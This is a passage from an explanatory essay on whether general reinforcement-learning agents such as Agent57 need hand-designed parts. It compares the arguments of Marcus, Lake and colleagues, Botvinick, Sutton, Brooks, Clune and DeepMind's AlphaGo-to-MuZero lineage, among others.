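| Montezuma's Revenge | Agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and a version of the 2016 method reached 5,000. Epsilon-greedy did poorly. |
| Other hard exploration games | No visible advantage over epsilon-greedy, which won by a wide margin on Gravitar. |
| The benchmark's original tuning games, mostly easy to explore | The 2016 method did worse on all but Seaquest. Random Network Distillation and the curiosity module matched epsilon-greedy but did not beat it. |

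This is the strongest evidence for the view. A method's success on Montezuma's Revenge did not predict how it would do on other hard exploration games, let alone on easy ones. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games came from stronger underlying agents, and not necessarily from better exploration. That explanation is awkward for the critic, since it means the basic learner was improving while people credited the bonuses. (The critic could reply that Rainbow is itself six improvements bolted onto DQN.)

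The experiment doesn't settle the question for Agent57, which trained for far longer and also has an episodic memory. The version of Random Network Distillation that Ali Taïga and colleagues used also left out other techniques that had been critical to the original agent's performance. And Agent57's controller can turn off the novelty reward by favouring policies that give it no weight. To a critic, the controller looks like one more patch, needed because the novelty bonus helps on Montezuma's Revenge but hurts on easy games. But the controller does more than limit that damage, because it also improved R2D2, which has no novelty bonus.

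Choosing parts this way also makes it hard to say whether an agent has knowledge of the games built in. In *Atari early*, Katja Grace (2020) considered whether Agent57 settled a 2016 survey question about when a well-funded lab could build a program that beats professional testers at every Atari game "using no game specific knowledge". She thought it probably did, but listed the knowledge condition among the points that were not obvious. The doubt is reasonable, since people who had watched agents fail at Montezuma's Revenge chose some of Agent57's parts and settings.

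### DeepMind's answer about breadth

Puigdomènech and colleagues agree with the critic that higher average scores don't show greater generality, but they reply that Agent57 improved scores on the games where agents did worst. Average scores had risen for eight years, but performance on the bottom 5% of games had barely changed, and agents published in 2019 were struggling with the same games as agents from 2012. Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human baseline on those games while staying above it on all the others.

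It is hard to pass the baseline on all 57 games with narrow patches, because a change that improves an agent's score on one game often lowers it on another. NGU, for example, did better on Pitfall! but worse on Surround. An agent that passes the baseline on every game with one set of hyperparameters must have avoided or reversed such losses, at least enough to stay above the baseline.

The Hacker News commenter praised DeepMind for emphasising the bottom percentiles over the average, but that measure most rewards fixing known failures one at a time, which the commenter disliked. The designers also knew all 57 games long before Agent57, so the 57 wins are good evidence of breadth across known games but much weaker evidence about new ones. The LessWrong user who defended Agent57 as an achievement also thought the main question was whether it would scale to problems people care about more than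 Atari.

### Why designers reach for special fixes

Two years before Agent57, Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) described how fragile these methods were. Irpan, a researcher at Google Brain, had expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks. It took six, even though he could ask the paper's first author questions. He tested it on a simple task, balancing a simulated pendulum by choosing one number, the torque. After fixing the bugs, he ran the program ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, and three of the runs failed.

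Irpan also complained that Rainbow needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a human-level median score on Atari games that most people pick up within minutes. He knew of no exploration method that worked consistently across all environments. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that supervised learning "wants to work" whereas reinforcement learning "must be forced to work".

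Irpan's diagnosis is almost the opposite of the Hacker News commenter's. He thought much of the trouble came from generality. An algorithm that assumes almost nothing about its task has trouble using what people already know about it, so it needs enormous amounts of experience to learn things that a programmer could have written in. His rule of thumb was that domain-specific algorithms work faster and better except in rare cases. If he was right, researchers who need a result on a particular task will keep being tempted to build in knowledge by hand.

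Competitors in MineRL, a contest to train agents to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, used handmade shortcuts. The organisers limited computing power and playing time but provided recordings of human play. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI research, all of the top nine teams restricted the actions their agents could take, and the top four had their agents learn longer sequences of actions and then choose among them. No team found a diamond. The team in second place, which only imitated human play, scored 42.41 points, while the best-placed team to use pure reinforcement learning came eighth with 8.25. Tight limits on experience favour handmade shortcuts, so the contest is poor evidence about where the field goes when experience is plentiful.

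Much of Irpan's account is now out of date. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, the programmer John Carmack estimates that agents trained on hundreds of millions of frames now match or beat the top reported human scores in most Atari games. He is more interested in newer work on learning from very little play, but he warns that its results come from games without randomness in the controls, where agents can exploit the emulator's predictability.

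The larger change is in practical use. In 2018, the best real-world examples Irpan could find were two Google projects, one of them to reduce the power used by data centres. By the end of 2025, according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025), reinforcement learning had become a major stage in training large language models, with rewards from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Irpan had listed two features of this approach as promising: a clean reward that is hard to game, and the use of reinforcement learning as a finishing step for a system that has already learned in some other way. Much of the model's prior knowledge comes from earlier training on text, so designers don't have to build it in as handmade parts. The Decoder reports that Karpathy expects this kind of fine-tuning to keep growing but thinks real breakthroughs will need fundamentally different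 ways of learning.

Irpan supported only part of this argument. He saw no reason why deep RL couldn't work given more time, and he thought agents might become more general by training on harder and more varied tasks.

### What the view predicts

Published papers already show that designers often chose parts after seeing failures. Researchers can test whether the gains needed those parts by giving older agents the same training time and equally careful tuning. They can also test whether the parts are tailored to the benchmark by running them unchanged on unfamiliar tasks. The conclusion about generality also depends on what "general" means. If it means that one algorithm can cope with 57 known games, Agent57 is more general than its predecessors. The critic's argument requires it to mean success on tasks that the designers had not seen.

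With that meaning, the view makes predictions that could turn out wrong:

- On unfamiliar tasks, an unchanged Agent57 should do little better than R2D2, even when rewards are hard to find.
- Removing a part should hurt on the games that prompted it and make little difference, or even help, elsewhere. On the results so far, Agent57's novelty parts roughly fit this pattern and its controller fits it less well.
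- New benchmarks should keep demanding new handmade parts, so the best agents should contain more of them as the years go by. A simpler agent that caught up through more experience, or by learning what designers used to supply, would count against the view.

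## The view that general agents need designed parts

Several researchers in psychology and AI think that a general agent needs the right structure from the start. In their view, a learner with little structure needs enormous amounts of experience and still can't adapt when the task changes. They disagree with critics of Agent57's added parts, who assumed that a more general agent would have fewer of them.

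Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, accepts that the handwritten programs of the 1960s and 1970s were neither robust nor general. But he contrasts today's learners with solvers, which are designed programs that can tackle any problem stated in a certain form. Programmers write a planner's search procedure, for example, without knowing which problems people will give it. Geffner considers solvers more flexible than learners that use no model, and thinks that general systems will have to bring the two together.

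### What AlphaGo Zero did not learn

In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The researchers wrote that it started *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. A successor, AlphaZero, also played chess and the Japanese game shogi. Marcus (2018), a psychologist at New York University, disputed the blank-slate description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that both programs rely on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how they turn out. DeepMind's programmers wrote this search procedure rather than having the programs learn it.

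The programmers also supplied the rules, the layout of the board and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears. For Go they added a procedure that exploits the board's symmetry, since a rotated position is equivalent to the original. They left it out for chess, where rotated positions aren't equivalent, and Marcus presumes that human knowledge of the two games guided the choice.

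He sums up the possible ingredients in a formula:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate ways of representing things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$, and only a minimal $a$, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. DQN had no rules, game-specific representations or tree search, so by this standard it is closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero. Marcus concludes that AlphaZero's extra structure explains part of its strength.

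That conclusion assumes that DQN would have failed at Go. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried it and didn't report the failure, but he has no evidence. His claim that the programmers built in the search is much better supported. He admits that nobody had systematically studied which kinds of built-in knowledge help across a broad range of tasks.

Marcus expected that a system for both board games and video games would need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero had. MuZero, which appeared the following year, handled both. It learned a model of each game instead of relying on the rules, so one of the built-in parts Marcus had listed could be learned. It still used a designed tree search, the part he had stressed most.

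Marcus proposed ten things that AI systems might need from the start, including representations of objects, a notion of causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who debated him in 2017, replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus found this ironic, because LeCun's best-known work, on convolutional networks, built in an assumption about images to help the networks generalise.

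Marcus rejects the objection that innate machinery is also learned because evolution is a form of learning. He says this only broadens the word "learning" to cover both sides of the debate. He sees evolution as a way of building machinery that already has knowledge in it. Animals may even inherit abilities that they could have learned, because learning can be dangerous, as it would be for a baby ibex on a cliff.

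### Who should supply the structure?

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes a related argument about Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after two hours of practice. Improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but they also needed long training. Two of the researchers watched an expert on video for two minutes, then matched or beat the professional's average score within 20 minutes of play. This was an informal test on single games, but the researchers needed far less experience with the game than DQN did.

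People can also change their goal in Frostbite without relearning the game. They can try for the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a few points or touch every ice floe exactly once. DQN would need retraining for each goal, because it learned which actions raise the score and has no model of the game to use for other goals.

Lake and colleagues attribute the difference partly to "start-up software", abilities that appear early in childhood. Infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other, and they expect other people to have goals. Someone who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite can therefore guess that the birds are dangerous without losing a life to them. People use such knowledge to build models of cause and effect that they can apply to new goals.

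A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a person comes to the game with years of experience, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said the objection restated their own point. They wanted machines to have that kind of head start, but took no position on whether designers should build it in or machines should acquire it.

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind objected to this neutrality. They accepted nearly all of the proposed ingredients, including prior knowledge and internal models, but wanted agents to learn their own models and how to use them. In their view, designers can write down intuitive physics and psychology because mature sciences exist for those subjects. Nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating, and even the game Frostbite involves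 knowledge of igloos and polar bears.

The two groups also disagreed about programs that learn handwritten characters. Lake and colleagues had written one that learned a new character from a single example, using a built-in assumption that characters consist of pen strokes. A DeepMind network could also draw new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake and colleagues noted that it needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the stroke program did too, because its designer's own experience served as pretraining. Their network also worked on pictures of faces without changes, whereas the stroke program would have to be redesigned.

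This is a good argument against putting detailed knowledge in by hand, but Botvinick and colleagues still accept designed parts. They allow convolution, attention, intrinsic motivation and episodic memory, as long as the built-in knowledge is generic and learning supplies the details. Agent57, which came three years later, has all of these except attention. So the two groups mostly disagreed about how specific the built-in parts should be.

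### EMPA: fast learning with a lot built in

Two of Lake's co-authors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, later helped build an agent with much more specific parts. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes this agent, called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent). It learns the rules of a game by writing a small program that states how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game.

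EMPA scores possible rules by Bayesian inference:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{observations}) \propto p(\text{observations} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a description of the game. Descriptions that predict what EMPA has seen get higher scores, and all of them start out equally likely. Suppose the player touches a blue block and it vanishes. EMPA knows 14 types of interaction, so each starts with a probability of about 7%. If "destroy" gives what happened a probability of 0.99 and each of the other 13 gives it 0.01, then "destroy" rises to about 88% after a single touch. (The values 0.99 and 0.01 are only for illustration.)

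EMPA can learn so much from one touch because it assumes that objects of the same kind always behave in the same way. It therefore explores by planning ways to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, whereas Agent57 looks for unfamiliar screens. Once EMPA has a likely description of the game, it simulates the game and searches for a winning plan, with extra credit for partial progress such as getting closer to a diamond it needs to collect.

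EMPA also has a meta-controller, which chooses long plans when the game is predictable and short ones when it changes quickly. If neither search succeeds, it looks for a few moves that avoid losing. People wrote the rules for this controller, whereas Agent57's controller learns from scores which policies to run.

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, most of them variants of 27 basic designs, and compared it with 300 people. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, so no one could guess from a picture of a key that it opened a door. They measured efficiency as

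$$\kappa = \frac{c}{n} \times \frac{c}{t}$$

Here $c$ is the number of levels the player finishes, $n is the number in the game and $t$ is the number of steps the player takes. A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who finishes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores about 1,600 times lower. EMPA and Double DQN, a variant of DQN, differ by roughly that much in a puzzle game called Bait.

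EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games, and it was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and Rainbow did no better on average. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, a point at which both deep RL agents were still exploring at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they didn't intend either of these deep RL agents as a serious model of human learning.

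EMPA also had far more help than the deep RL agents. The researchers gave it a list of objects and their positions and told it which object it controlled and which were walls, while the deep RL agents had to learn from images. Most importantly, EMPA wrote its descriptions in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the language the games were written in. Its designers had chosen a vocabulary that fits these games very well, although it still allows more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions of a game with ten kinds of objects. EMPA could also take up to 24 hours to plan its way through a game, which paused until it moved, while the human players had to play in real time.

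The list of objects can't fully explain the result. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's exploration with epsilon-greedy, the agent still had the objects and the description language but failed about as often as Double DQN. Removing parts of the planner also made it fail on more games. EMPA is therefore good evidence that built-in structure can make learning very fast when it matches the task. It doesn't show how well the approach would work when the match is poor, which the researchers call an open question.

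### LeCun's six modules

In 2022, as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun proposed an agent with six modules, though his answer to Marcus might suggest that he wants a single undivided network. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the modules in detail, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives a shorter account.

| Module | Job | Does it learn? |
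|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task and sets subgoals | It should, but LeCun leaves open how |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Yes |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts what may happen next | Yes, largely by observation |
| Cost | Measures present discomfort and predicts future discomfort | The prediction learns, but designers fix the measure of present discomfort |
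| Actor | Proposes actions | Partly: it can search for a plan or use a learned policy |
| Short-term memory | Keeps past, present and predicted states with their costs | It fills up with experience, and LeCun suggests a trainable design |

To make a plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results and the cost module scores them. The actor revises the series to lower the cost, carries out the first action and then plans again. This is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore suggests training a policy network to imitate the plans, so that the agent can do familiar tasks without planning.

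The modules are separate but *differentiable*, which means a training program can calculate how a small change in one module would affect the cost computed by another. People design the layout, and training can adjust several modules together. LeCun wants one part, the *intrinsic cost*, to stay fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't drift in a bad direction. It measures present discomfort, which might be high when a robot has a low battery or isn't standing up.

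LeCun's proposed world model predicts an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel. A driver, for example, needs to know where other cars may go but not how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta AI calls this design a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. The designers don't build in the concept of an object but hope the model will learn it from video. The blueprint is therefore compatible with LeCun's reply to Marcus, because it fixes the modules but leaves most of the knowledge to be learned.

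LeCun and his collaborators have built some of this. In 2025, a team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The team used it to control robot arms in two laboratories, which picked up and placed objects by planning toward a picture of the goal. People supplied the pictures, so the test didn't show that an agent could set its own subgoals. Late that year, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to continue the research at a new company. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he co-wrote, presents a smaller JEPA that learns from pixels with a simpler training objective than earlier versions.

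### Sutton also specifies components

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, famously criticized building human knowledge into AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Yet in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), he too divides an agent into parts: a policy, a value function, a model of the world and a perception component that keeps track of the situation. He says these parts are common to several fields, from psychology to control theory, and leaves out anything specific to one organism, world or application.

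His 2025 proposal, the OaK architecture (for "options and knowledge"), adds a way for an agent to create its own subgoals. The agent constructs a feature of its situation, such as having a key in hand, and makes achieving it a subgoal. It learns an *option*, a way of behaving that achieves the subgoal, then learns a model of where the option leads and uses the model to plan. All the components keep learning. If OaK worked, it would address the question LeCun left open about subgoals. In 2025 it was not yet a complete working agent.

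Sutton and LeCun both accept designed components, and their lists overlap a good deal. Sutton does reject building in knowledge of a particular world, which people could mistake for a rejection of all structure.

### Where does domain knowledge begin?

Every learner needs assumptions. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single algorithm is best for every problem. It is therefore more useful to ask how many tasks an assumption suits, and what happens on the others, than to ask whether a learner makes assumptions.

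The Go programs' rotation procedure is clearly specific to Go, since it would do harm in chess. Convolution is much more widely useful. It assumes that a pattern has the same value wherever it appears. That is only roughly true even on a Go board, where a pattern can have a different value near the edge than in the centre, but the rest of the network can learn to correct for the difference.

EMPA is less flexible. Suppose a mushroom sometimes helps players and sometimes kills them, purely by chance. EMPA would look for a condition that explains the difference, such as what the player is carrying, because its interaction rules are deterministic. Tsividis and colleagues think they could extend it to handle such cases, but they would have to change its design.

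Designed parts of the same kind, such as episodic memories, can assume more or less about the world. Agent57's episodic memory stores learned descriptions of screens and assumes little about what they contain. Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues (2020), in *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*, want a memory that would let an agent relive an experience and talk about it. Their design, inspired by the mammalian brain, records objects and the relationships between them. This would make the memory easier to search, but it assumes that objects and relationships are the right way to divide up the world. The team had built only some of the components, and its results were preliminary.

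Agent57's controller chooses among 32 policies by their recent scores, a general mechanism that could help on many tasks. But the policies' settings are suited to Atari. If a reward came an hour after the action that earned it, none of the policies would have a long enough time horizon, and someone would have to add one by hand.

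## The view that learning replaces designed parts

Adding a longer time horizon by hand is a small example of what Richard Sutton thinks AI researchers should avoid. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use more computation work best in the long run. On this view, designed parts help only until computers are fast enough for an agent to learn what those parts supplied.

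### Sutton's argument from history

Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan projects as if their computers will never get faster, and on a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Sutton accepts that this always helps in the short term, but he thinks the gains then level off, partly because the added knowledge complicates a program and makes it harder to scale up. In his view, the breakthrough eventually comes from applying far more computation to search or learning.

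He gives four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by exploiting special features of the game. They succeeded about 20 years later than in chess, by combining search with a value function learned through self-play. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used statistical methods and much more computation. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs to detect edges and other features they had chosen by hand, and deep networks later made these methods obsolete.

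These cases don't all favour learning. Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, which relied on search. He picked the cases himself, so we can't use them to estimate how often the pattern fails. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to hold.

The supply of experience is one likely limit on how far learning can replace designed parts. A computer can play millions of games of chess or Go against itself, each with a clear result, and people have recorded huge amounts of speech and pictures. A faster computer doesn't produce more experience of a real robot or a rare disease, so built-in knowledge should stay useful there for longer. The best reply is that an agent can get its knowledge from other data instead of from a designer. V-JEPA 2, for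 example, needed few robot recordings because it had already learned from internet video.

There is also a gap in the reasoning from faster computers. Suppose a handmade part makes an agent learn $k$ times as efficiently, and the computation that researchers can afford doubles every $d$ years. An agent without the part will match what the agent with it can do today after

$$T = d \log_2 k$$

years. If $k$ is 10 and computation doubles every year, that takes about 3.3 years. But the agent with the part can run on the new computers too, so it would still be ahead by a factor of ten. The part loses only if its advantage shrinks as computation grows, or if it prevents the agent from using the extra computation well. Sutton believes that this usually happens, but falling costs alone don't show it.

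Deep RL provides some evidence for this view. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value function together. In the study, general methods for keeping neural-network training stable did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning, across a variety of environments. But people designed the general methods too, so the study supports general parts over specialised ones more than it supports learning over design.

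Sutton wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods", meaning ways for an agent to find good approximations for itself. He would leave out researchers' own ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry, because he thinks the world is too complex for such ideas to capture. By this test, EMPA's 14 types of interaction should be removed. Agent57's controller should probably stay, but the 32 policies it chooses from are harder to defend because their settings are suited to Atari.

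Sutton tells researchers not to build in assumptions about space and symmetry. Convolution builds in such an assumption, yet he mentions without complaint that modern vision networks still use it.

### Brooks: the human work has moved

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week after it came out, in *A Better Lesson*. He first argued that the most celebrated image-labelling networks depend on convolution, which people designed. He thought that making a network learn the same thing for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

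Brooks argues more broadly that human work has moved to choosing the architecture and training method, and to collecting and labelling enormous sets of examples. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Even with tens of millions of training images, the network had not learned to work out an object's real colour from the pixels. Engineers could build in a stage that does this or prepare a training set that teaches it, but Brooks thinks they would be putting in human knowledge either way.

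A learned system can involve a lot of hidden human work. Sutton's best reply is that this work is easier to reuse than work on handcrafted parts. An object detector for Pitfall! is no help in Pong, whereas DQN used one network design for every game. A design that serves 50 tasks can take much more effort than a detector and still take less effort per task.

Brooks also doubted that the extra computation would become available, citing computer architects who reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. At that rate, the 3.3 years in the example above become 66. Researchers can get around this by using more chips for longer, as some did when they increased Atari training a thousandfold between 2015 and 2020. But this strengthens Brooks's complaint about cost, because only very large companies can pay for such training. It also doesn't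 help a small robot that has to carry its own computer. At the time, self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

A reader who commented on the essay thought both men were right. The reader suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, but admitted that this is hard to do. Convolution does it fairly well, and EMPA's deterministic rules do it less well.

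### Clune's proposal to automate the design

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019), then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, asks how much of the human work that Brooks describes could be done by an algorithm. He thinks most of the field follows a "manual AI approach", in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and then somebody has to combine them into a working machine. His partial list of building blocks includes replay buffers, LSTMs, value functions, discount factors, backpropagation through time and intrinsic motivation, all of which Agent57 has.

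Clune thinks people underestimate the second phase. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, so researchers can't choose each one separately. Even if they only had to include or exclude each block, 6 blocks would allow 64 combinations, 13 would allow 8,192 and 50 would allow about $10^{15}$. Clune knows of a few successful efforts to combine about six to thirteen blocks, but he expects general AI to need dozens or hundreds. Agent57 is a small example of the problem, since its designers tested it by removing or changing a few parts and left most of the combinations untried.

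Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as many of the blocks as possible. He bases his case partly on history. In computer vision, researchers first wrote whole systems by hand. They then designed features by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, they trained networks to learn the features too, which worked better and on more tasks. Clune expects the same shift from hand design to learning in the methods that networks use to learn. By 2019, automatic searches had found network architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

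Clune also points out that evolution, a simple process, has already produced general intelligence in the human mind. That proves it is possible, but he admits that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation. He describes animal brains as many different modules wired together in a particular way, so evolution's example does not support the idea that general agents will be undivided networks. An AI-GA could likewise produce a highly modular agent without anyone choosing the modules.

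The proposal rests on three "pillars":

- **Learning the architecture.** An outer program tries different network designs and keeps those that learn well.
- **Learning the learning algorithm.** One method trains a network's starting weights so that an ordinary algorithm can adapt them quickly to a new task. Another trains a recurrent network on many tasks until it can learn a new one through changes in its internal activity, with its weights fixed.
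- **Generating the training environments.** A program creates tasks for the agent and presents them in a useful order, as a school curriculum does.

Clune considers the environments the hardest and least-studied pillar. Programs that play against themselves automatically get a suitable opponent, but practice at Go won't teach them to drive or write poetry. A program that designs new environments needs a measure of success, and testing directly for intelligence would be useless at first. Clune borrows the example of trying to breed intelligent bacteria by giving them IQ tests, which they would all fail, leaving no way to choose which ones to keep.

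Brooks's objection applies here too. Clune acknowledges that learning the learning algorithm shifts the work from designing algorithms to designing environments, so he wants to automate that too. Even then, people might have to supply some of the networks' building blocks and choose settings for the outer program.

Clune thinks the AI-GA route is more likely than manual design to produce general AI first, though he is highly uncertain. He expects manually designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term, so Agent57's success a year later isn't evidence against his view. But a long run of success for designed parts wouldn't refute it either, unless people stated in advance how much computation the learned alternative should need.

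### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The best example of designed parts disappearing is a series of DeepMind programs. Over about four years, they played a wider range of games while their designers supplied less knowledge of each one.

| Program | What the designers removed | What they still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Starting point | Human games, handmade features of Go positions, the rules, tree search |
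| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and handmade features | The rules, some Go-specific design, tree search |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Go-specific design, so that one method could also play chess and shogi | The rules of each game, tree search |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, which a learned model replaced in planning | Network design, tree search |

Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) describes this work as part of a decade of removing human assumptions from AI. Lightspeed has a financial interest in that description because it invested in a company founded by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, but the table largely supports it.

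Tree search remained at every step. Marcus counts it as innate machinery, whereas Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Both can therefore cite these programs as evidence, but they disagree about whether learning ought to replace a general search procedure.

During the same period, other DeepMind researchers went from DQN to Agent57 by adding parts. The two trends are compatible because the board-game programs lost knowledge of particular games, while the Atari agents gained mechanisms meant for any game. Some Atari games also give a beginner less to learn from than Go does. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins, so even random play produces a result to learn from, and the opponent improves as fast as the program does. A random player in Montezuma's Revenge scores nothing and has no opponent to learn from.

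MuZero had high average scores but failed on Venture, which shows that removing the rules did nothing to help an agent find rare rewards. Several of Agent57's added parts were designed to do that. The board-game programs therefore support Sutton's view most strongly where experience is easy to gather and every game ends with a useful result.

### Could reward be enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the bolder suggestion that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment would develop most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger needs perception to identify nuts, planning to decide where to bury them and memory to find them again, so it doesn't need a separate goal for each ability.

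Supporters of this view use AlphaZero as their main example. Earlier Go researchers had divided the game into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still became good at all four, and it found new opening sequences.

The hypothesis concerns what an agent tries to achieve and leaves open how people should build it, so it is compatible with an agent that has a designed episodic memory, such as Agent57. Silver and colleagues also allow for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. They say designers can supply such knowledge to artificial agents, but expect learned knowledge to matter more in richer and longer-lived environments.

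TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) includes the objection that the thesis is too vague to mean much, and that its supporters offer little specific evidence beyond noting that known solutions are consistent with it. The objection is serious because, if an agent fails to develop planning, a defender can always say that its environment wasn't rich enough or that the agent wasn't good enough at maximising reward.

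AlphaZero is also a poor test of whether planning can arise from reward, because its designers wrote the tree search. Clune describes better evidence from recurrent networks that had no built-in planner. After researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on many simple tasks, the networks passed tests meant to distinguish agents that plan with a model from agents that don't, though Clune calls the tests imperfect.

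AlphaZero gives the paper some support, because it shows that one objective can produce several skills that people had previously treated as separate problems. Slides for a course at McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, and it is more useful as a thought experiment than as a finding. Researchers could test its idea by choosing an ability, leaving out any part designed to provide it, and checking whether the ability appears.

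On Atari, R2D2 was trained to maximise the game score, but it scored nothing on Pitfall! because it never found a reward to learn from. Silver and colleagues answer that agents can also learn from other signals in their experience, such as predictions of what they will see, and that an agent's internal reward can differ from the goal its designers set. NGU's novelty reward is an example of such an internal reward. But when designers choose such a signal by hand, the game's reward alone is not enough for that agent in practice. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

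### Learning from experience

Large language models raised a new problem for this view, because learning replaced many designed parts but human knowledge came in through the data. They became far more general than any Atari agent by learning from human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that learning from human data gave AI its present breadth, but argue that it also limits AI, because an agent that imitates people can't go far beyond what people know. They write that high-quality human data is running out and that progress from supervised learning on it alone is slowing, though they give no measurements.

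Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continually over months or years from the results of their own actions. They prefer rewards based on those results, whereas people often train language models on a judge's opinion of an answer that no one has tried yet. If a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, for example, a neural network could build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust how the network combines those signals. Part of the reward would be learned, but a person would still set the goal.

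Their example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by interacting with a formal proving system. It resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero in that it started from human work.

Silver and Sutton also complain that researchers discarded useful ideas from reinforcement learning when they turned to language models. They want better value functions, exploration methods, world models and ways to reason over long periods. Agent57's designers worked on the first two. Their list fits Sutton's distinction between knowledge and methods for acquiring it, as does his OaK architecture, which specifies components but leaves their contents to learning.

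Sutton repeated the case in Singapore in June 2025. He showed a video of an infant exploring its toys and argued that language models lack this ability to create new knowledge through experience (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). Silver went further and left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, January 2026). NVIDIA, which is working with the company on computing infrastructure, quotes him as saying that researchers have largely solved the "easier problem of AI", building systems that know what people know.

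The company's plan is stricter than AlphaProof's. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pre-training. The learning algorithm might not be designed by hand either. According to a September report in Fortune (2026), the company's head of reinforcement learning was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new learning algorithms. An agent that starts without human data would also have to find its first rewards on its own, as Agent57 had to in Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge.

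## Whether the parts are needed and whether they carry over beyond Atari

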